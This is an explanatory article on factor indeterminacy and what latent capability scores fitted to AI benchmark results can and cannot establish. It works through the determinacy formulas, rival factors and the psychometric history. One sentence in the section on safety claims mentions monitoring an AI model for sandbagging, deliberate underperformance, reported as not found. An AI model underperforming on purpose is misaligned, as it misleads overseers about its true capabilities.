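# Factor indeterminacy and what AI capability and propensity scores measure

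## Benchmark tables, latent factors and the claims built on them

Factor indeterminacy is a property of the common factor model, a statistical model that accounts for the correlations among several test scores by positing one or more unobserved variables. The model can fit the scores perfectly and still leave open where each test-taker stands on those variables. The mathematician Edwin Wilson raised the problem in 1928 in a review of the psychologist Charles Spearman's book on a general factor of human intelligence. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, have argued about it ever since. AI researchers now fit the same family of models to results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They derive quantities such as "general capability" from these models, and some of these quantities have entered developers' safety assessments.

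### From a table to a hidden quantity

Factor studies start from a table of test results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, calls this table a response matrix. Each row is an AI model, each column is a test item, and each cell is the result. On tests of multi-step tasks, a row is usually an AI model together with a scaffold, the software that supplies tools and handles errors, so part of what looks like the AI model's ability comes from the scaffold. Cells can also be empty. The table for the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, which covers 72 AI models and 1,055 problems, is only 88.8% full because older AI models were tested only on the earlier problems. Most factor studies use a less detailed table, in which each column is a whole benchmark and each cell is a single score.

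In a benchmark table, the same AI models do well on almost every benchmark. This correlation between scores is a pattern across many AI models, so concluding that a particular model has more general capability requires both a hypothesis and an assumption. The hypothesis is that an unobserved variable produces the correlations, and the assumption is that the scores suffice to locate a given AI model on that variable. Factor analysis can test the hypothesis, but a good fit provides no evidence about the assumption.

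### The common factor model

In words, each benchmark score is a weighted sum of what all the benchmarks share plus something peculiar to that benchmark. In the notation of Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*,

x = Λξ + ε

Here x is the list of one AI model's scores on p benchmarks, each in standard deviations above or below the average. The symbol ξ is the model's position on the common factors, which are fewer than the benchmarks, and Λ is the table of loadings, the weights that connect each benchmark to each factor. With a single factor and standardized scores, a loading is the correlation between a benchmark and the factor. The last term, ε, is the list of unique factors, one per benchmark. Each covers whatever affects only that benchmark's score, such as special knowledge the questions require, a quirk of format,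 test questions that leaked into the training data, or luck.

The model assumes that the unique factors correlate neither with the common factors nor with one another. It follows that the correlations among the benchmarks must have the form

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Φ holds the correlations among the common factors and Ψ the variances of the unique ones. With one factor this shrinks to two rules. The correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, and each benchmark's variance of 1 splits into the squared loading and a unique remainder. To see why, multiply (λ₁ξ + ε₁) by (λ₂ξ + ε₂) and average over all AI models. The average of ξ² is 1, every term with an ε in it averages to zero, and λ₁λ₂ is what remains.

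In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) fitted one factor to the scores of 156 AI models on ten benchmarks. The benchmarks include GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Terminal Bench (tasks at a computer's command line) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions from many fields).

| Benchmark | Loading | Variance due to the factor | Unique variance |
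|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.943 | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| Terminal Bench | 0.834 | 0.696 | 0.304 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.768 | 0.590 | 0.410 |

Only the loadings come from the paper. The two right-hand columns, and all figures below for these three benchmarks, are calculated here on the assumption that the one-factor model is exactly true. Multiplying each pair of loadings gives a correlation of 0.79 between GPQA Diamond and Terminal Bench, 0.72 between GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and 0.64 between Terminal Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. An analyst who sees only the correlations can recover the loadings from them. For example, 0.79 × 0.72 / 0.64 is 0.89, the squared loading of GPQA Diamond.

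Fitting a single factor to three benchmarks doesn't test whether one factor is enough, because three loadings can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations. With ten benchmarks, ten loadings have to reproduce 45 correlations, so the hypothesis can fail. Haznitrama and colleagues report that their factor accounts for 75% of the total variance, which is the average of the ten squared loadings. This figure doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks pin down the factor, which needs a separate calculation.

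### Component, factor score, ability

The phrase "capability score" covers at least three different quantities.

A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of their total variance as possible. It assumes no hidden cause, and anyone with the table can compute each AI model's value exactly. Because it summarizes total variance, it includes some variance that a factor model would assign to the unique factors. In the three-benchmark example, the first component accounts for 81% of the total variance and the factor for 72%. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component accounts for 79.4% of the total variance in a set of frontier AI models' scores, while the first factor of a three-factor solution accounts for 74.5% of the common variance, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Composite leaderboards also summarize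 observed results and need no hidden variable. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows that AI model ranked first of 74 on one such leaderboard in November 2026.

A factor score estimates an unobserved variable. Like the component, it is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, but its weights favor benchmarks with little unique variance. In the example, the usual regression method gives GPQA Diamond about 65% of the weight, Terminal Bench 21% and Humanity's Last Exam 14%, while the component's weights are each close to a third. This difference can change which AI model ranks higher. For example, one model might be 1.5 standard deviations above average on GPQA Diamond and average on the other two benchmarks, while another is half a standard deviation above average on GPQA Diamond and a full one above on the others. The first model would have the higher factor score but the lower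 component score.

An ability, in the sense of item response theory (IRT), comes from a model of single questions. The common two-parameter logistic version gives the chance that AI model i passes question j as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the AI model's ability and bⱼ the question's difficulty. The discrimination aⱼ sets how sharply the chance of passing rises as ability passes difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is one half. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this model to put AI models on one mathematical scale although they faced tests of different difficulty.

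In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the same curve to whole benchmark scores instead of single questions. They used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which covered less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit places AI models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. GPT-5 at its high setting has an estimated ability of 2.65, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has 1.60. The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reading, at 0 and its slope at 1. For that benchmark, the formula gives the two models expected scores of about 93% and 83%. The method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now computes from 41 benchmarks.

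Ho and colleagues used a single scale for simplicity, though they acknowledge that capability is not one-dimensional. Their residuals show this, with Claude models scoring higher than the fit predicted on a software engineering benchmark and lower on GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark where Gemini models scored higher than predicted.

### What can be uncertain about a latent score

Someone who distrusts such a score may have any of several problems in mind, and the remedy for one does nothing for the others.

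**Identification** is the question of whether the data determine a model's parameters. In the Rosetta Stone model, adding a constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. That is why the authors pinned WinoGrande. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the developer's in-house version of the index instead fixes an older Claude at 130. These choices are as harmless as choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The shape of the curve matters more, because a different curve could stretch one part of the scale relative to another while keeping every AI model in order. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of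 the intervals. For the factor model, Peeters lists conditions under which the loadings and unique variances have only one solution, apart from the sign of each factor.

With two or more factors, an analyst can rotate the axes, adjust the loadings to match, and still reproduce exactly the same correlations. This rotational indeterminacy matters when factors are named, because the names apply to the axes the analyst chose. For example, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 language models with three factors, including "Language modeling" and "Comprehension". A single factor can't be rotated, although its sign can be flipped, but one factor may be too few. The LessWrong post *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on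 GPQA-type questions, while many AI models show the reverse, and no single index can produce both orderings. The post uses four axes instead, which raises the question of rotation again.

**Sampling error.** Loadings are estimated from a finite set of AI models, and a different set would give somewhat different loadings. By the standard approximation, a true correlation of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.07 in a sample of 29 and 0.03 in a sample of 156. Both figures are probably too small, because they treat the AI models as independent draws when many are versions of one another. The benchmarks are also a selection. Anthropic refits its index 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of its benchmarks, and takes the error bars from the spread of the resulting scores.

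**Factor indeterminacy.** Even if the loadings are known without error, there is only one factor, and the factor model fits perfectly, the AI models' positions on the factor are generally not fixed. Each AI model in the three-benchmark example has three observed scores but four unobserved quantities, the common factor and three unique ones. Lower unique factors can always offset a higher position on the common factor, leaving the three scores unchanged. Across the whole set of AI models, the common factor must have a variance of 1 and must not correlate with the unique factors. These requirements add only a handful of equations, however many AI models the table includes, so many different sets of positions satisfy them all.

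Adding more AI models does not reduce the indeterminacy, because each one adds three scores and four unknowns. With 156 AI models there are 468 scores and 624 unknowns, and with ten times as many there are 4,680 scores and 6,240 unknowns. A larger sample reduces sampling error and so makes the loadings more precise, but Peeters finds that the indeterminacy remains even with data on an entire population, "irrespective of sample size". It disappears only as the number of benchmarks that fit the factor model grows to infinity. The problem is easy to miss because software prints one factor score per AI model, whether the data determine that model's position almost completely or hardly at all.

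### The claims at stake

Four kinds of safety claim may be based on scores like these. The first is a ranking of AI models by how much of the hidden quantity they have. Anthropic, for example, put Claude Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on its index and Claude Opus 5 at 160.73, with 95% intervals that overlap almost entirely. The second is that an AI model is below a dangerous threshold. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research, basing this mainly on staff's daily use of the model and only partly on the index. The third is about the rate of progress. In April 2026 Anthropic found that its index had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Claude Mythos Preview as before, depending on where it placed the break between the two periods. The fourth is that a harmful tendency is absent, such as the finding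 that internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 turned up no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A latent score could support such a claim only if it were a score on a propensity factor, which is inferred from how AI models tend to behave rather than from what they can do.

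## How to calculate whether a factor is determinate

Whether a latent score can support any of these claims depends partly on how precisely the tests determine the factor. An analyst can calculate this from the loadings in a few lines.

### More unknowns than tests

As in the three-benchmark example, there are generally more unobserved variables than tests: p test scores must determine p + m unobserved variables, where m is the number of common factors. Peeters traces this account of the problem to Wilson.

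The count shows that there is always a shortfall, but not how much of it is in the common factor. In a one-factor model, the total shortfall always equals the variance of one standardized variable and is divided between the common factor and the unique factors. If the tests are strong and numerous, nearly all of the shortfall is in the unique factors, where it has little effect on a claim about general capability. If the tests are weak or few, much of it is in the common factor.

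### The best available score

With one factor, the score on test j is λⱼξ + εⱼ, and the variance of εⱼ is 1 − λⱼ². To estimate ξ, an analyst adds up the test scores with weights. The best weights are λⱼ/(1 − λⱼ²), which gave GPQA Diamond 65% of the factor score in the three-benchmark example. The weighted sum is

W = sξ + e, where s = Σ λⱼ²/(1 − λⱼ²)

and e collects the weighted unique factors. Each unique factor adds its squared weight times its variance to the variance of e, which comes to λⱼ²/(1 − λⱼ²), so the variance of e is also s. The part of W due to the factor has variance s², the rest has variance s, and the factor's share of the whole is s²/(s² + s), or

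ρ² = s/(1 + s)

This is the square of the determinacy coefficient ρ, the correlation between the score and the factor. No other weights give a higher correlation. For any weights wⱼ, the ratio of factor variance to other variance in the score is (Σwⱼλⱼ)²/Σwⱼ²(1 − λⱼ²), which is at most s by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Dividing W by 1 + s gives the regression factor score, written ξ̂. *Reliability estimates for three factor score predictors* (Beauducel, Harms and Hilger, 2016) compares it with two other common scoring methods and proves that all three are equally reliable when there is only one factor. In that case their scores differ only in scale, so switching between methods can't reduce the indeterminacy.

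For example, five tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 contribute 1.78, 0.96, 0.96, 0.56 and 0.33 to s, for a total of about 4.6. So ρ² is 4.6/5.6, or 0.82, and ρ is 0.91. The tests determine 82% of the factor's variance, leaving 18% undetermined. This undetermined share, 1 − ρ², is also the mean squared error of the score (Beauducel and Hilger, 2021, *Coefficients of factor score determinacy for mean plausible values of Bayesian factor analysis*). Its square root, 0.42, is therefore the typical distance between an AI model's score and the model's position on the factor, in standard deviations of the factor.

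Strong tests add far more to s than weak ones. A test with a loading of 0.5 adds 0.33, one with 0.7 adds 0.96, one with 0.9 adds 4.3 and one with 0.95 adds 9.3. A small error in a high loading can therefore change s by more than several weak tests add to it.

### Building rival factors

The psychologist Louis Guttman showed in 1955 what the missing 18% permits. Take any variable u that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and doesn't correlate with any of the tests. It can be a list of coin tosses, provided these conditions hold. Then define

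ξ′ = ξ̂ + √(1 − ρ²) u

The variance of ξ′ is ρ² + (1 − ρ²), which equals the required 1. Its correlation with each test is that test's loading, because u is uncorrelated with the tests. Subtracting λⱼξ′ from each test score leaves a remainder that serves as the new unique factor. These remainders have the right variances and don't correlate with ξ′ or with one another, so ξ′ meets every requirement of the model. The score ξ̂ doesn't, because its variance is only 0.82 and it correlates with the remainders it leaves.

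Reversing the sign of u gives another valid factor, ξ″ = ξ̂ − √(1 − ρ²) u. The correlation between the two is ρ² − (1 − ρ²), or

γ = 2ρ² − 1

This is Guttman's minimum correlation, the lowest possible correlation between two valid factors. For the five tests it is 0.64. Two factors built from unrelated choices of u correlate at ρ², here 0.82, so the typical correlation is higher than γ.

The table applies the construction to eight invented AI models. Their test scores have exactly the correlations that the five loadings imply. The variable u is +1 for Models 1, 4, 6 and 7 and −1 for the others. Factor A is the factor score plus 0.42u, and Factor B is the factor score minus 0.42u.

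| AI model | Test 1 (0.8) | Test 2 (0.7) | Test 3 (0.7) | Test 4 (0.6) | Test 5 (0.5) | Factor score | Factor A | Factor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 1.22 |
| Model 2 | 1.40 | −0.01 | 1.41 | −0.20 | −0.37 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Model 3 | 0.20 | 1.41 | −0.01 | 1.40 | −0.37 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 1.04 |
| Model 4 | 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.20 | 1.37 | 0.20 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
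| Model 5 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −1.41 | −1.40 | 0.37 | −0.61 | −1.04 | −0.19 |
| Model 6 | −0.20 | −1.41 | −1.41 | 0.20 | −1.37 | −0.90 | −0.48 | −1.33 |
| Model 7 | −1.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1.40 | −1.37 | −0.95 | −0.52 | −1.37 |
| Model 8 | −1.40 | −1.41 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.37 | −0.82 | −1.25 | −0.40 |

Model 4 ranks second of the eight models on Factor A and fifth on Factor B. Model 2 scores slightly higher than Model 1 on Factor B, although Model 1 did at least as well on every test. The unique factors make up the difference. For example, Model 1's score of 1.40 on Test 1 is 0.8 × 2.07 − 0.26 using Factor A, and 0.8 × 1.22 + 0.42 using Factor B. Measures of fit can't distinguish the two factors, because both are consistent with the same scores and the same loadings.

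Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, calls such sets of scores "mathematically exchangeable" and complains that few textbooks mention them. The accompanying software, described in R Documentation's *Understanding Factor Score Indeterminacy with Finite Dimensional Vector Spaces*, builds several perfectly fitting sets of scores for any loadings a user enters.

If each standardized variable is drawn as an arrow of length 1, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Every valid factor makes the same angle with the factor score, so together the valid factors form a cone around it. In the five-test example that angle is 25°, and factors on opposite sides of the cone are 50° apart. Peeters draws the case of ρ² = 0.5, where the angle to the score is 45° and opposite factors are at right angles. The score then correlates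 at 0.71 with each valid factor, even though two of those factors can be uncorrelated with each other. If ρ² is lower still, γ is negative, and an AI model that is high on one valid factor will tend to be low on the opposite one.

The angle also shows how much rankings can differ. If two variables are jointly normally distributed, the share of pairs they order differently is the angle between them divided by 180°. For factors 50° apart this is 28%, close to the 8 of 28 pairs that Factors A and B order differently in the table. At ρ² = 0.9, the most different factors are 37° apart and order about a fifth of pairs differently. At ρ² = 0.99, they still order about 6% differently.

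### How many tests it takes

If all p tests have the same loading λ, the formula becomes ρ² = p/(λ⁻² + p − 1), which Beauducel and Hilger (2023), in *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?*, use to set benchmarks for acceptable determinacy. Solving it for p gives

p = [ρ²/(1 − ρ²)] × [(1 − λ²)/λ²]

rounded up to a whole number of tests.

| Loading of every test | Tests for ρ² = 0.8 (γ = 0.6) | Tests for ρ² = 0.9 (γ = 0.8) | Tests for ρ² = 0.95 (γ = 0.9) | Tests for ρ² = 0.99 (γ = 0.98) |
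|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 21 | 48 | 100 | 520 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 27 | 57 | 297 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 16 | 34 | 176 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 104 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 56 |

Published thresholds need recalculating before use. The same 2023 paper gives .69 as the "loading size" that four tests need for ρ² = 0.9, but .69 is the squared loading. The loading itself is 0.83, and four tests with loadings of 0.69 reach a ρ² of only 0.78. Rules of thumb that count tests and ignore loadings are no more reliable. In *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory*, Ward recommends at least six to eight items per scale, which gives a ρ² of 0.85 to 0.88 with loadings of 0.7 but only 0.67 to 0.73 with loadings of 0.5.

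The equal-loadings formula is the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of a test made of several equivalent parts, and Ward uses this match to treat γ as a lower-bound estimate of reliability. Reliability in this sense differs from repeatability, which people often mean when they call a benchmark reliable. Beauducel and colleagues point out that coefficients of this type count the specific content of each item as error. A perfectly repeatable benchmark can therefore have a loading of 0.7, if about half the variance in its scores is specific to it. Averaging ten runs reduces the random variation in a benchmark's score but doesn't remove this specific variance.

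### What two tests can show

Evaluators sometimes have only two measures of a trait and the correlation r between them. If both tests have the same loading, that loading is √r, and

ρ² = 2r/(1 + r)

For r = 0.58, this gives 0.73 and a γ of 0.47. Ward calculates that γ reaches zero at r = 1/3, so two tests that correlate at 0.33 are compatible with two valid factors that are uncorrelated with each other.

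But the correlation determines only the product of the two loadings. Loadings of 0.95 and 0.61 also give 0.58, so the same data are consistent with a ρ² of 0.91 and a γ of 0.82. Equal loadings give the lowest possible ρ², so if a single factor produces the correlation, ρ² is at least 2r/(1 + r) and can be anywhere between that value and 1.

With a third test, an analyst can solve for all three loadings, as the previous section did for GPQA Diamond. For example, a third test with a loading of 0.7 on the same factor will correlate at 0.53 with both original tests if their loadings are equal, but at 0.67 with one and 0.43 with the other if their loadings are 0.95 and 0.61. A reader can't solve for the loadings when a paper reports only one correlation between two safety tests, so any ρ² computed from that correlation depends on an assumption about the loadings.

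### Determinacy in the limit

Since ρ² is s/(1 + s), it reaches 1 only if s is infinite. Peeters proves a general version of this for any number of common factors. As the number of tests p grows without bound, the part of the factors that the tests don't determine shrinks to zero, and all the rival factors converge to the factor score. Peeters also proves that, under the theorem's conditions, no finite number of tests is enough to make the factors determinate.

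The conditions matter as much as the result. All the tests, including those added later, must fit the same model, with a number of common factors that stays finite. The number of tests that load on each factor must grow in proportion to the total. Every unique variance must be above zero. And among the tests that load on a factor at all, the strength of the loading relative to the unique variance must never fall below some positive minimum, however small. (A further technical condition rules out loadings that cancel exactly.)

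Without the minimum, adding tests may not bring ρ² close to 1. If the first test contributes 1 to s, the second one half, the third a quarter, and so on, then s never exceeds 2 and ρ² never exceeds 0.67, even with infinitely many tests. Something like this could happen to benchmark designers if the best tests of an ability came first and later ones were less and less related to it. Added tests may also stop measuring the factor an evaluator started with, since different additions can lead to different factors.

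Progress toward the limit is also slow. In the table above, going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes eleven times as many tests, because s has to rise from 9 to 99.

The one exception for a finite set of tests is when a test has no unique variance. Its loading is then 1, and the factor is identical to that test. Psychometricians call this a Heywood case. Peeters leaves it out, but *Conditions for factor (in)determinacy in factor analysis* includes it in the exact conditions under which a finite set of tests makes a factor observable. In practice, a Heywood case is more often a sign of a problem with the estimate than of a test that measures the factor perfectly, because almost any benchmark score partly reflects luck or content specific to that benchmark. A sample that is too small, or a model with too many factors, can push an estimated loading toward 1. A single loading of 0.99 makes ρ² at least 0.98,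 whatever the other tests are like.

### Several factors

With more than one common factor, each has its own determinacy. In the notation of the previous section, with Λ for the loadings, Φ for the correlations among factors and Ψ for the unique variances, the value for factor k is the k-th diagonal entry in

ρₖ² = 1 − [(Φ⁻¹ + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹]ₖₖ

and γₖ is again 2ρₖ² − 1. With one factor, Φ is 1 and ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ is s, which gives back s/(1 + s).

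Suppose "reasoning" and "coding" each have three tests, with loadings of 0.7 on their own factor and zero on the other. The formula gives a ρ² of 0.74 for each factor if the two are uncorrelated, and 0.79 if they correlate at 0.8, because each factor's tests then carry some information about the other factor.

The gain does little to help distinguish the two factors, because the borrowed information is about what they have in common. For the difference between an AI model's reasoning and its coding, the same calculation gives a ρ² of only 0.37. Because this is below 0.5, two valid solutions could largely disagree about which AI models are better at reasoning relative to coding. Anyone claiming that an AI model has an unusual profile of abilities needs to know the determinacy of that difference, which can be lower than the values for the separate factors suggest.

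The choice of scoring method also starts to matter here, because the regression score distorts the relations between factors, even though it still has the highest possible correlation with its own factor. In the example, the two regression scores correlate at 0.91, while the factors correlate at 0.8. *The trade-off between factor score determinacy and the preservation of inter-factor correlations* (2023) compares this distortion with the determinacy lost by scores that preserve the correlations. An evaluator who ranks AI models on one factor will want the regression score, but one who studies how the factors relate may accept lower determinacy to preserve their correlations.

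### A procedure for evaluators

1. **Get the right loadings.** Published tables may list loadings, squared loadings or the weights of a principal component. Component loadings run higher. For five tests that all have factor loadings of 0.7, they are 0.77, and putting them into the formula gives a ρ² of 0.88 where the right answer is 0.83. With several factors, the correlations among the factors are needed too, and any rotation has to come before the calculation, because ρₖ² belongs to the axes as finally placed.

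2. **Check that the model fits.** Multiply the loadings to reproduce the correlations, and compare them with the observed ones. Two versions of the same benchmark will usually correlate more than their loadings predict, because they share content that the model assigns to their unique factors. Counting both as separate tests overstates s. Merging them into one score is the simplest remedy.

3. **Compute s, ρ² and γ, then drop the strongest test and compute them again.** Without the test at 0.8, ρ² in the five-test example falls from 0.82 to 0.74 and γ from 0.64 to 0.48. If the result depends mostly on one test, the factor is close to being that test under another name.

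4. **Correct for the number of AI models.** The formula treats estimated loadings as true, and this tends to flatter the scores. In simulations with three uncorrelated factors, six tests per factor, loadings of 0.4 and 200 test-takers, Beauducel and Hilger found an average computed ρ of 0.748, while the scores in fact correlated at 0.708 with the factors. With loadings of 0.8 the two figures were 0.959 and 0.955. They recommend reporting a correction alongside the coefficient. The one they tested, due to the psychologist David Budescu, subtracts from ρ² the quantity

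   (p − 2)(1 − ρ²)/(n − p − 1) + 2(n − 3)(1 − ρ²)²/[(n − p)² − 1]

   where n is the number of test-takers. It brought 0.748 down to 0.719. For the five-test example it lowers ρ² from 0.82 to 0.80 with 30 AI models and hardly changes it with 156. Because AI models are not independent draws, the effective n is probably smaller than the count. Pass/fail results need extra care, and *Bias of determinacy coefficients in confirmatory factor analysis based on categorical variables* (2023) deals with how far the computed coefficient can depart from the real one for data of that kind.

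5. **Use the AI models that the claim is about.** Loadings estimated on weak and strong AI models together partly reflect the gap between the groups. Beauducel and Hilger's 2023 paper gives an example with five tests in which removing a large difference between two groups lowers ρ² from 0.83 to 0.74. A claim about the order of frontier models calls for loadings estimated among frontier models, although there may be too few of them to estimate loadings well.

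6. **Compare the remaining uncertainty with the gap that matters.** If the variables are normally distributed and ρ² is 0.82, an AI model whose factor score is half a standard deviation above another's has about an 80% chance of being higher on the factor. This reading assumes that there is one factor to be higher on, which is exactly what some psychometricians deny.

Software can do the arithmetic, but packages report different quantities. The function documented in Revelle's *fsi*, part of the R package psych, returns ρ². According to a comment in its source code, *R/fsi.R*, the corresponding function in another package returns ρ. A value of 0.9 therefore means a γ of 0.8 in psych and 0.62 in the other package. The default method in *R/fsi.R* also departs from the formula above when factors correlate. Following that method by hand for the reasoning and coding example gives 0.50 instead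 of 0.79, so with correlated factors it is safer to compute the matrix formula directly.

None of these checks detects error from differences in how test-takers use an ability. The factor model gives each test a single loading for everyone, but people and AI models may draw on the same ability to different degrees in the same task. One might solve a coding problem by general reasoning and another mostly by recalling similar code. *How to improve the regression factor score predictor when individuals have different factor loadings* (Beauducel, Hilger and Weide, 2025) reviews earlier work showing that such differences can reduce the real determinacy considerably. That work also showed that, if the individual loadings vary independently of one another, the correlations among tests look the same as they would if everyone shared the same loadings. An evaluator then can't tell from the published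 correlations that the computed ρ² is too high. The paper proposes a check that involves refitting the factor model repeatedly, leaving out one test-taker each time, but this requires the full table of scores.

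## What follows when many factors fit the same data

In the five-test example, ρ² is 0.82. Model 4 ranks above Model 2 on one valid factor, and Model 2 ranks far above Model 4 on another, although both factors fit the same scores and loadings. An evaluator can treat the missing 18% as ignorance about a single quantity that the tests measure imperfectly, or conclude that the tests never determined a single quantity. Psychometricians have defended both readings for decades.

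### Wilson's objection to *g*

Spearman theorized that performance on every mental test depends on a general factor, *g*, and a factor specific to that test. If this is true, the correlations among tests must follow the product rule, which anyone can check without observing *g*. Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, remarks that the early factor analysts found this almost magical. But Spearman also treated *g* as something people have in different amounts, which the product rule doesn't establish.

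Wilson had just discovered the gap when Spearman came to Harvard to talk about the theory. At a dinner there, Wilson tried to explain to Spearman and the other guests that *g* might not be unique, but none of them could follow the argument. Wilson raised it again in letters to Spearman and then in publications over more than a decade. The objection applied even if the theory fit the data perfectly. As Peeters summarizes it, several constructed variables could serve as *g* equally well. If the order of two people depends on which of these variables an analyst picks, the fit doesn't determine which person has more *g*.

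Spearman defended the uniqueness of *g* in print. A test that measured only *g* would in principle have removed the indeterminacy, but under his theory every test also measures a factor specific to that test. With such a test, the other tests would be unnecessary anyway.

In the 1930s the mathematician Henry Piaggio made the disagreement precise by splitting *g* into a part that the test scores determine and a part that they leave open (ξ̂ and √(1 − ρ²) u in the previous section's notation). He kept the first part fixed and varied the second to build different variables that could each serve as *g*. He also showed that the open part vanishes as the number of tests grows to infinity. Defenders of *g* could therefore attribute indeterminacy to a shortage of tests. Critics could answer that every actual set of tests is finite. Steiger also calls the appeal to an infinite set circular, because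 nobody has explained how to recognize the missing tests without assuming that they measure the same factor.

### Guttman and the meaning of a factor

Guttman's 1955 paper extended these results to correlated factors and gave the minimum correlation γ. It also moved the argument from people's scores to the meaning of the factor.

Factor analysts usually name a factor after the tests that load on it. If reasoning tests have the highest loadings, they call it "reasoning". But Guttman's index implies that when ρ² is 0.5, two variables can have identical loadings on every test and no correlation with each other. An analyst going by the loadings would call both "reasoning", although people who are high on one are no more likely than anyone else to be high on the other. Peeters also concludes that the fitted parameters don't determine what the factor means, and so rejects the common belief that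 researchers can ignore indeterminacy if they publish only loadings and never compute scores.

Guttman's index matters less to someone who believes that there is one real factor and that people's positions on it are merely unknown. At most one of the two most extreme candidates is the real factor, so such a person has little reason to care how far apart they are. They need to know how closely the score follows the real factor, which ρ or its square measures. Each index can be calculated from the other, but reporting only one of them favors one view of whether a single real factor exists.

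### Components instead of factors

Interest in the problem revived in the 1970s. Schönemann and Wang (1972), in *Some new results on factor indeterminacy*, derived bounds on the minimum average correlation between rival sets of correlated factors. For uncorrelated factors, the minimum average across all common and unique factors is (p − m)/(p + m), where p is the number of tests and m the number of common factors. With five tests and one common factor, it is 0.67, whatever the loadings. Because the loadings don't affect this average, higher loadings on the common factor make it more determinate but make the unique factors less determinate.

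Schönemann and Wang also examined indeterminacy in maximum likelihood factor analysis, a standard way of estimating loadings. In its usual form, this method orders the factors from most to least determinate, so an analyst who adds a factor to improve the fit will tend to get one on which people's positions are especially uncertain. Schönemann and Wang included empirical examples to show how much the problem matters in practice.

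In 1976 Schönemann and Steiger proposed giving up the unobserved variable. In their regression component model, each test score is still a weighted sum plus a remainder, but the quantities in the sum must be weighted sums of the observed scores. Principal components are the best-known case and have no rival solutions.

With a component, the remainders can't all be uncorrelated, as Steiger acknowledges. If an analyst uses the factor score from the five-test example as the component, the remainders of Tests 1 and 2 correlate at −0.41 by this report's calculation, whereas the factor model requires zero. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. Steiger distinguishes several reasons for fitting a factor model, including reducing many measures to a few and finding the common causes of a set of correlations. A component works well for reducing measures, but it can't be a common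 cause of the scores because the analyst computes it from them.

Components can be computed exactly, but Wilson, who started the argument, didn't regard them as the answer either. In *Note on Factor Analysis*, Wilson and Worcester (1939) concluded that Harold Hotelling's method, now known as principal component analysis, doesn't yield meaningful traits. They supported this with an example from the theory of mixtures of gases that can convert into one another.

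Yet anyone who publishes factor scores has, in a sense, already moved to components. Beauducel, Leue and Hilger (2016), in *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators in order to compute factor score*, start from the assumption behind most factor models, that the factor produces the test results. Computing a score reverses this, because the score is produced from the test results. If the model was attractive because it described a cause, the scores lack that advantage. Beauducel and colleagues recommend checking how well the score alone reproduces the correlations among the tests. In the five-test example, it gives 0.68 for Tests 1 and 2 instead of the observed 0.56, and it overstates every other correlation by the same 22%. Scores can therefore fit rather badly even when the factor model they come from fits perfectly.

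Psychometricians agree that the published number is a weighted sum of test results, but they disagree about whether it also estimates something else.

### One factor with a distribution

The statistician David Bartholomew argued in 1981 that factor indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty, which psychometricians had made into a puzzle. According to Peeters, Bartholomew thought many of them had treated a person's position on the factor as an unknown constant to be solved for. In the factor model, the position is a random variable. Before any test results come in, it has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Bayes' theorem then combines this distribution with the results to give a narrower posterior distribution, with mean ξ̂ and variance 1 − ρ².

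For Model 4 in the invented example, the posterior has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.42, so there is a 95% probability that its position is between −0.63 and 1.03. Model 2 has a mean of 0.82. If the uncertainties about the two AI models are independent, there is about an 85% chance that Model 2 is higher on the factor. On this view, an analyst who reports these figures has fully dealt with indeterminacy. Later Bayesian work by Murray and Irit Aitkin extended this approach by treating the unobserved positions as missing data and simulating them together with the factor model's other unknowns.

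This position is appealing because it makes factor analysis no stranger than other kinds of inference. If a thermometer leaves a patient's temperature uncertain by half a degree, infinitely many temperatures are consistent with its reading, but the patient still has only one. By the same reasoning, a range of possible positions for Model 4 is not evidence that there are many factors.

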